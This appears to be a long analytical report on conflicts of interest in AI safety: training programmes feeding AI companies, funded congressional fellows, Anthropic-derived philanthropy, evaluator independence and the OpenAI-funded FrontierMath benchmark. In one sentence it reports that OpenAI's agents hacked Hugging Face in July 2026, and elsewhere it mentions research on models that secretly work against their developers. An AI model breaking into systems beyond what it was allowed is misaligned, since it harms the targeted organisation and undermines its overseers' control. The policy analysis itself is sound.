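GovAI's graduates have gone to the British institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those without a longer-term job in AI governance after a year were mostly in graduate school, temporary work or other fields, including technical safety. One person went from a fellowship at ERA, a smaller programme, to GovAI and then to Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*.

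### How safety advocates helped create the companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers of Astral Codex Ten to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He thought AI safety already worked like this. People who feared that AI could end the world were friends with the people building it and had helped start the leading companies.

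DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders warned about the harm AI could do if companies built it badly. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to start Anthropic. Alexander wrote that effective altruists and their allies, convinced by Anthropic's emphasis on safety, provided most of the money in a $580 million funding round.

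Alexander nonetheless wanted to keep the alliance. The companies paid for good safety research and gave the researchers access to their latest models. A campaign against the companies might also make ordinary AI researchers see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Above all, he thought shaming companies would slow only those that responded to it, which would put firms that cared less about safety in the lead.

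He considered rules that would let only three big companies research very advanced AI, provided they did it slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. This is close to the deal between Baptists and bootleggers that the R Street Institute warns about, though advocates on the Baptist side rarely describe it so openly.

The history is good evidence that the safety community supplied AI companies with founders, money and credibility. It is weaker evidence that this support made the industry grow faster, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without it. Google, for instance, had the money and researchers to build large models without DeepMind.

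One reader commented on Bergal's essay that if field-building gets credit for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replied that it should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would face these dangers "more blindly". She also expects field-building to have a much smaller effect on AI capabilities from now on, because so much other money and talent has come into AI.

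Bergal's accounting is fair, but she was defending her own team's grants, and no one can observe what would have happened without the movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, offered a more useful distinction in the same discussion. He thinks some field-building is very good and some very bad, and he asks whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. A funder can apply that test without deciding who was responsible for OpenAI's creation.

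### Funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

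A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay fellows in this way. Lazzaro called the influence covert and saw it as an example of Silicon Valley trying to sway government from the inside. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, agreed that the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress. "That is a conflict of interest," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

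Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It says it does not screen applicants for ideology. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against burdensome regulation. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, so "covert" is no longer a fair description.

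The critics were right that fellows have a conflict of interest, at least under the Institute of Medicine's definition. A fellow owes a senator impartial advice but is paid by donors who want particular policies. The conflict is milder if the fellow hopes for a permanent job with the host office, as many do, because pleasing the senator then matters more than pleasing the donor. A fellow who still held shares in a former employer such as OpenAI would have a more serious conflict.

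But the donors' interest differs from the industry's. Two of Horizon's fellows worked on export controls for advanced chips, which cost Nvidia sales. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another fellow, joined a Democrat in questioning Nvidia's dealings with China and introduced a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones. Such rules might help American AI developers compete with Chinese rivals, so they don't prove that the fellows were hostile to the industry. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of the feared distraction among the public, but they did not study legislators.

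### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy writing about the dangers of AI, left for Anthropic in November 2025. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wanted to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave, and he thought his background suited the task. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about.

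Carlsmith thinks a frontier developer can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish credible evidence of it, set an example for other companies and support regulation. He thinks the good Anthropic does in these ways probably outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks his own work there could do good even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall.

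He concedes a great deal to the other side:

- Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on safety, and he is adding to the problem.
- The company's culture, his salary and his shares could all distort his judgment.
- The public may take his move as a sign that he trusts the company more than he does.
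- He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan to prevent it.

Carlsmith writes that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks the only real justification for trying is that somebody else would build it anyway. He supports a coordinated halt and thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone.

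Someone can consistently think that a company should not exist and that it needs careful people while it does, just as a police officer may disapprove of a law and still prefer that decent people enforce it. The reader who called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" was therefore too harsh. But the argument for working there depends on careful people changing what the company does, and Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business.

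Carlsmith negotiated some protection. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. His shares are a bigger problem. A reader on LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking them when someone in his position might have to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford for the shares to lose value, and admits that some risk remains. Refusing the shares, or giving them away irrevocably, would have removed more of that risk.

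### Who would have gone anyway?

If a programme trains 100 people and 30 of them join frontier developers, but half of those 30 would have joined anyway, the programme adds 15 people to the companies' staff. Whether that is good depends on what those 15 people do.

Suppose each person who works on safety does 1 unit of good. The table gives the total for three ways of dividing the 15, first if each person in capabilities does 1 unit of harm and then if each does 10.

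| What the added 15 do (invented) | Harm of 1 each in capabilities | Harm of 10 each in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 in safety | +15 | +15 |
| 13 in safety, 2 in capabilities | +11 | −7 |
| 5 in safety, 10 in capabilities | −5 | −95 |

The middle row is close to the eight-to-one ratio that MATS gives for its alumni. In that row, the programme does more good than harm unless a person working on capabilities does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a person working on safety does good.

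Field-builders think the harm is much smaller than that. A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated why with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, although ten would also be a reasonable guess. But this reasoning assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the world mainly needs more time before dangerous systems arrive, the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm that a better ratio may not offset.

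The top row may also be too generous, because safety work can improve products. Paul Christiano, now at CAISI, helped develop a method of training models on human judgments, which he saw as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Anyone who accepts the growth claim would therefore subtract something for safety staff too.

Other adjustments could go either way. If a company has a fixed number of safety jobs, some of the 15 only took jobs that other applicants would have filled, which reduces both the credit and the blame due to the programme. Some might otherwise have worked for a government institute that needed them more. The programme may also have steered the 15 who would have joined anyway from capabilities to safety.

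The share who would have gone anyway is a guess in this example, and the real share is hardly better known. In a 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. The team surveyed people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to, so it missed those who took a course and lost interest. In the MATS survey, only 8% of alumni who described their job applications said the programme had not contributed to their progress. But people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, and alumni who made friends and wrote their first research paper through a programme may overstate its influence.

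A lottery would better show how these programmes affect participants' careers. GovAI and MATS turn away many good applicants, so they could admit borderline applicants at random and, a few years later, compare the careers of those admitted and those rejected. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has discussed admitting applicants at random. Until someone tries this, programmes could remove some of the guesswork at little cost by publishing the employer and type of job for each year's graduates.

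### Resignations

Some employees leave AI developers in protest, which suggests that working at one does not take away people's independence. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 because he could not reconcile the work with his values.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other staff to rethink their work, and his post received more than 115 million views.

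Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry would hardly raise their price. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. This restraint makes him more credible, because a person trying to hurt the company would probably have claimed more.

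Coxon's case is strong evidence that at least one insider kept his own judgment when doing so cost him money. It is less informative about the training programmes. He worked on pretraining, so he was helping to build the systems he feared, and four months gave the company little time to change his mind. People whose views gradually shifted to match their employer's would not resign, so nobody can count them.

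Silence is also hard to interpret because Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped some former employees from criticizing it. It has stopped making these agreements and no longer enforces the old ones, and Carlsmith thinks it was wrong to have them. But some people who left while they were in force may have had criticisms they could not publish.

Resigning also ends whatever influence a person had inside the company. Carlsmith's defence of working at Anthropic depends on some staff staying, objecting and sometimes winning, even when it costs the company money. Outsiders rarely see these internal disputes. A published case of safety staff delaying a profitable model against managers' wishes would support his side better than resignations do.

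## Safety charities funded by the wealth of AI companies

Coefficient Giving, which supports MATS, GovAI and the other training programmes, also funds much of the research on the dangers of AI done outside the AI companies. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders have promised to give away most of their stakes. Charities that test or criticise AI developers may soon depend mainly on people who got rich from one of those developers.

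### From OpenAI's donors to Anthropic's investors

In March 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was unusually frank, but disclosing a conflict of interest still leaves the decision with the people who have it.

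The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and was a non-voting observer on its board. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the same year, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later took a job at the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the latest revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models. So a founder of the largest AI safety funder now helps write the safety rules of a company in which that funder's main donors invested.

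### How much Anthropic stock does Good Ventures hold?

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit to the New York Times, whose article is excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

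Kevin Bass, who thinks safety groups spread hysteria about AI, says the foundation was Good Ventures. In a post on X, Bass (2026) said the shares were worth more than $7.7 billion in September and made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The foundation's tax returns can't settle this, because the latest one listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the couple moved the shares. Good Ventures then had assets of $7.94 billion. If it later received shares that grew to $7.7 billion, and nothing else changed, the shares would make up 49% of the total. "Most" might therefore be a slight exaggeration, or it might be right if the foundation has spent down its other assets.

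The $7.7 billion figure is plausible too. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025. Ignoring any new shares issued since, a stake worth $500 million at that price would be worth $7.7 billion at a valuation of about $950 billion. Two months after Bass's post, Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. American private foundations have to list their investments in their tax returns, so if Good Ventures has the shares, its return for the year to June 2025 should show them.

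Bass goes much further and concludes from the figure that the safety charities are part of a "regulatory capture machine". He says they cannot judge Anthropic honestly because its failure would cripple them. But the tax return shows that Good Ventures had almost $8 billion and spent $377 million in a year without the shares in question. Good Ventures' grantees would lose the prospect of much larger budgets if Anthropic failed, but most could probably survive.

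Bass also says that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is on Anthropic's payroll. Here Bass confuses a company with its shareholders. Anthropic doesn't decide what Good Ventures funds, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

### The money still to come

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most of any listing in history. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Transformer valued the pledge at about $38 billion in March, when the company was worth $380 billion. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

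Anthropic is also setting up a fund, which it will own outright. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving, which Anthropic pays for separately. The only use the company describes in any detail is help for workers who lose out because of AI. If the fund ever supported a charity that evaluates Anthropic's models, that charity would have a conflict of interest.

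Many employees will have money to give as well. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), about half take part in a donation-matching programme, and the company added three shares for each one that some early hires gave.

| Source of money | Size | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares | $7.7 billion in September, by Bass's estimate | In a non-profit that their spokesman would not name |
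| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price | A public promise |
| Anthropic's own fund | 5% of its shares, $75 billion at the listing price | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |
| Anthropic employees | No published total | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, about $130 billion in October | Has the power to appoint OpenAI's board |

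These values can change fast. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he expects AI wealth to add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. His figure comes from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who thought the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create most of $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors would have to spend 10% of that each year to reach $37 billion. By late November only Anthropic had listed.

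Berger was talking about giving to every cause, and much of the money will probably go to malaria nets, vaccines and farm animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field. Even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

The donors may also give more slowly than Berger expects. David Callahan, who edits the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually keep their promise, since they could hardly leave that much money to their children.

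### When the donor's shares fall

A hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, with 70% of it in shares of a single AI developer, and spends 5% a year. To show the effect of depending on one company's shares, the table compares it with a foundation that has only 10% in the developer, assuming all other investments keep their value.

| Developer's shares (invented) | Budget with 70% in the developer | Budget with 10% in the developer |
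|---|---|---|
| No change | $500 million | $500 million |
| Halve | $325 million | $475 million |
| Double | $850 million | $550 million |

If the shares lose half their value, the first foundation has to cut its grants by 35%. Its staff therefore have a reason to hope the developer does well, even if none of them owns shares.

A fall in the developer's share price would hurt a charity that the foundation supports less than critics tend to assume. Suppose the charity gets $5 million a year from the foundation and publishes a report that cuts the share price by 10%. The foundation would lose $700 million, so its yearly budget would fall by $35 million, or 7%. If it cut every grant equally, the charity would lose $350,000, which would be unpleasant but bearable. The charity has more to fear from the report annoying the people who decide on its grant, because it could then lose the whole $5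 million.

Charities went through a similar collapse in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. Many had been counting on grants from the Future Fund, which gave away FTX money, and the promised grants disappeared. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so its donors are unlikely to fail in the same way. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that charities could keep gifts of honestly earned shares even if AI companies later crashed, whereas some FTX money had to be returned.

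In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) takes the case of Redwood Research as a sign that independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood is a non-profit that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to help analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that such groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

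Moskovitz and Tuna have no stake in OpenAI. If their investments influenced Redwood, they probably made it harsher on OpenAI, because Anthropic stands to gain when its main rival looks careless. Such bias would be hard to spot, since harsh findings look independent. There is no sign that it happened here.

A foundation may also have a reason to keep its AI shares. In a 2017 paper, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that a foundation can do more good by investing in the firms it opposes, because it has the most money when those firms are doing the most damage. If AI advances quickly, a foundation with AI shares can pay for more safety research. But this hedge fails if an accident causes the shares to crash, because the foundation would have less money when scrutiny is urgent. A foundation could also get much of the benefit by buying shares in chip makers instead of in the companies whose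 models its grantees have to judge.

### Capture that nobody intends

In March 2026 a contributor to the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, argued that Anthropic's wealth could capture its overseers without anyone wanting it to. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some went to work at AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable, which made these employees rich. They now donate through advisers and funds that effective altruists built, including to groups that evaluate or criticise their employers.

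The argument is that donors can shape the field through their choice of what to fund, without threatening anyone or asking for a favour. Anthropic employees are likely to give to work that fits with the company's continued existence, such as alignment research, tests that feed into its safety policy and moderate governance proposals. They are less likely to support groups that want the company to slow down or stop. The groups they favour hire more people and publish more, and after some years those groups set the field's idea of what sensible work looks like.

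On this account, capture begins when a group can no longer publish something that would threaten its funders, even if it never has reason to. Kwak's definition of regulatory capture, taken from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, is narrower because it requires intent and action by the industry. The essay describes something closer to a conflict of interest caused by dependence on funding. A critic who says "capture" appears to claim that oversight has already failed, whereas the essay presents the problem as a serious concern that deserves investigation, not a diagnosis.

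The author also conceded that Anthropic's employees disagree with each other and that some may support groups that campaign for a pause. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund work on AI, and the author acknowledged that their money could dilute Anthropic's. The author did not know what rules Coefficient Giving had on conflicts of interest.

One reader thought the essay had overlooked hiring. Anthropic hires people who believe in its approach, so its staff would agree on many things even before they had any shares. Another reader objected to describing Anthropic as trapped by its incentives, because its leaders choose to build these systems and could stop.

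The hiring point shows the main weakness in the mechanism. Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake won't give to a group that wants one, whether or not they own shares. Recipients face the same pressure whether donors are biased by their shares or sincerely disagree, but selling the shares would do nothing about sincere disagreement. Comparing employees who still hold Anthropic shares with former employees who have sold theirs could help separate the two explanations. If money biases donors, those who have sold should be more willing to fund Anthropic's critics.

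The essay made three predictions for the following five years, which makes it easier to test than most writing on the subject.

| Prediction, by March 2031 | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic shares supplies more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits | No published total for the field; many employees' shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Groups that have called for binding limits on developers grow more slowly than the field | No published comparison |
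| METR grows more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from government or outside the industry | No published comparison |

Whether the first prediction comes true will depend on how people count. Suppose Good Ventures supplied 60% of the field's money and half its assets were Anthropic shares (both figures are invented). One could then trace 30% of the field's funding to Anthropic by counting half of each grant, or none of it if Good Ventures had paid for its grants by selling other investments. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in AI safety, so how people count this one donor's grants could decide the result.

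The prediction about METR is a poor test. METR turns down money that other evaluators may accept, so it could grow more slowly even if every donor at Anthropic admired it.

The author also said the argument would be proved wrong if, by 2031, more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and charities' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. The limits Anthropic has faced so far, the export controls of June 2026, came from the Commerce Department and ended within three weeks.

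### Silence and dissent

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In *Anthropic delenda est*, she writes that "Anthropic is not 'the good one'". She considers the company especially harmful because it has spread the idea that superintelligence can be safe if the right people build it.

Her charge fits the selection mechanism, but a single refusal is weak evidence for it. Coefficient Giving might have refused because it thinks street protests don't work, or that they make it harder for other grantees to talk to companies. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient Giving turned down groups hostile to Anthropic while funding similar groups that campaign against OpenAI.

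Moskovitz's views also count against Elmore's explanation. On the day Anthropic went public, he told the New York Times that the company and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". A donor who wanted to protect the value of his foundation's shares would have kept quiet, especially that day. Still, Moskovitz doesn't assess grants himself, and the people who do may be more cautious than he is.

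The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS also complained that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic said it made the change because stopping alone would help less responsible developers get ahead.

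More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Nobel laureates, authors, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Thomas Metzinger signed, as did the three researchers whose paper exposed undisclosed company ties in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. So did the heads of several safety groups, including Elmore, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and CAIS's own director, Dan Hendrycks.

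This is good evidence that the safety movement as a whole has not fallen silent. CAIS organised the campaign even though Open Philanthropy had given it more than $5 million in 2022. Neither CAIS nor MIRI had a published policy on donations from developers' employees when Transformer looked into this in March, so written rules don't seem to be what makes a group outspoken.

Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to create a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful.

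It is harder to tell why others did not sign. The statement's website displays about 90 names, and none is listed as a member of METR, Redwood Research or any of the five training programmes that Coefficient Giving supports. Hendrycks has reported that some groups were afraid to sign. As the organiser, he would have heard their reasons, but he also had a motive to attribute missing names to fear. Some groups surely disagreed with a statement that singled out Anthropic when its rivals are building the same thing. Evaluators also need the cooperation of every developer and may avoid such campaigns on principle.

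Fear of losing future funding could affect a charity's behaviour well before any money arrives. Kaufman suggested in December 2025 that donors should give sooner because Anthropic's employees would soon be funding the same charities. If donors can plan around that money, so can the director of a small charity deciding whether to sign a letter. This may be the most worrying form of funding dependence, because grant records would not show it.

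### Which safeguards would work?

Coefficient Giving has fairly strict rules for its own staff. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relevant financial interests and close relationships, including friends, mentors and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can require a second reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. These rules would have covered the ties behind the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

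Coefficient Giving's published conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to report a good bottle of wine from a grantee, but it doesn't cover the main donors' Anthropic shares. It defines a conflict of interest as a clash between an individual's private interests and their duties at Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their private interest when they moved the shares, worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit, which was a real sacrifice. The public can't find out which non-profit holds them. If it is Good Ventures, the budget that Coefficient Giving spends still depends on Anthropic's share price. The Institute of Medicine committee discussed this kind of problem as institutional conflict of interest, which the policy doesn't address.

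Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. It requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a charity that owns no shares can still depend on donations from shareholders. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

Publishing the holdings would be the easiest improvement, though readers would still have to judge how much they mattered. Selling the shares would go further by ending the foundation's dependence on one company, but an ordinary index fund would still contain plenty of AI stock, and the donors' friendships and beliefs would not change. Selling could also mean giving up large gains. If Bass's figure is right, selling for $500 million in early 2025 would have left charities with about $7 billion less by September 2026. This argument against selling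 is weaker now that Anthropic has listed, because the foundation would be selling after the gain.

Blind trusts are poorly suited to this problem. When politicians use one, a trustee buys and sells on their behalf so that they don't know what they own. But everybody would know that this trust had started with Anthropic shares, and unless the trustee sold them, grant-makers could work out how the trust was doing from the stock market.

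An endowment would protect the charities more directly. A group that needs $10 million a year could spend 5% of a $200 million endowment annually and never have to ask for a renewal. Ten such endowments would cost $2 billion, about a quarter of what the couple's stake was worth by Bass's estimate. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this model, having received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Three of its leaders signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, though they might have done so without the money, since the institute was already outspoken. The drawback of endowments is that nobody can easily cut off a charity that becomes lazy or mistaken.

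Governments could also pay, and taxpayers have little stake in Anthropic's share price. But the British and American institutes belong to departments that want AI companies to invest and grow, and the White House could tell the American one to stop publishing. Berger adds that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. A compromise would be to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets most of its budget from fees that nuclear companies must pay whatever it finds.

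Coefficient Giving has called for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". New funders would help only if their money came from a different source. A thousand Anthropic employees would have more varied opinions than one couple, but they would all own Anthropic stock, and many might ask Coefficient Giving where to donate.

Of these options, endowments funded by selling Anthropic shares look best for groups whose main job is to judge developers. The donors could choose which groups to endow, so the selection problem would remain at the start, but afterwards they would have no grant to withhold. The shares would have to be sold first, because a charity endowed with Anthropic shares would still want the company to succeed, and even more of its budget would depend on that success than before.

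## Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. An endowment would free the evaluator from relying on donors, but it could still depend on the developer in four ways.

The most obvious form of dependence is payment, as with the auditors hired under the White House accord. Access matters as much, because outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model or see how the company monitors its own AI agents. The company may also control what the evaluator publishes, through a confidentiality agreement or a right to remove passages. The evaluator's staff may hope to work for the company one day, probably for a much higher salary.

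An evaluator that refuses payment from the companies it tests still depends on them for access. Refusing payment may even make access more important, because donors support an evaluator largely for what it can see inside the companies. If it lost that access, it would probably lose some of its donors.

METR, the non-profit that Bass accused of being on Anthropic's payroll, takes no money from developers. Apollo Research, which studies models that secretly work against their developers, takes the opposite view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It thinks evaluators should get fair pay and hopes the field will come to resemble larger, older industries. This position is reasonable because an evaluator that refuses fees has to find donors, and many donors to AI safety got rich from AI. But readers can take a fee into account only if they know about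 it, and in the best-known case they didn't.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks progress in AI and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To prevent leaks, Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. Many assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

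On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models solved about 2%. In a new version of its paper, Epoch then thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor who posts as Meemi drew attention to this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi wrote that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians who was paying, and that even some of the paper's named authors probably didn't know. AINews reported that Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, said six contributors had told her the same thing.

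Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the contract for the delay. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

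This account reflects worse on Epoch than Besiroglu's first reply, in which he said that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder. According to the later statement, Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI was partly responsible for the secrecy, but Epoch was responsible for not telling contributors that there was an industry sponsor.

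### What OpenAI could do with the problems

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise.

A promise not to train on the questions would not address another worry. A company that owns a very hard test can improve its models by running the test on dozens of small experimental ones and keeping the methods that score best. Some contributors had probably hoped to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, but they may have helped bring those abilities closer. Other people in the discussion thought this effect was small and that telling the public how fast AI was advancing mattered more. The mathematicians could not weigh this for themselves when they agreed to take part.

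Epoch later published a result that embarrassed its sponsor, OpenAI, when it could have kept quiet to protect a client. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* took the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. The gap was not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better set-up, and it had tested its model on an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch used 290.

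In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the planned holdout set was inadequate because OpenAI would still own and see the statements of the 50 problems, and could have its own mathematicians solve them. Epoch's later, harder Tier 4 problems partly meet this objection, because OpenAI can't see the held-out ones at all. The table uses the counts and scores in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from the first half of 2026.

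| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problem statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had gained from seeing the solutions, its model should have done worse on the held-out problems. It did worse on them in Tiers 1–3 but better in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about one time in five, so the test would detect a company that had memorised the answers but not one that had gained a few points.

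### What Epoch changed

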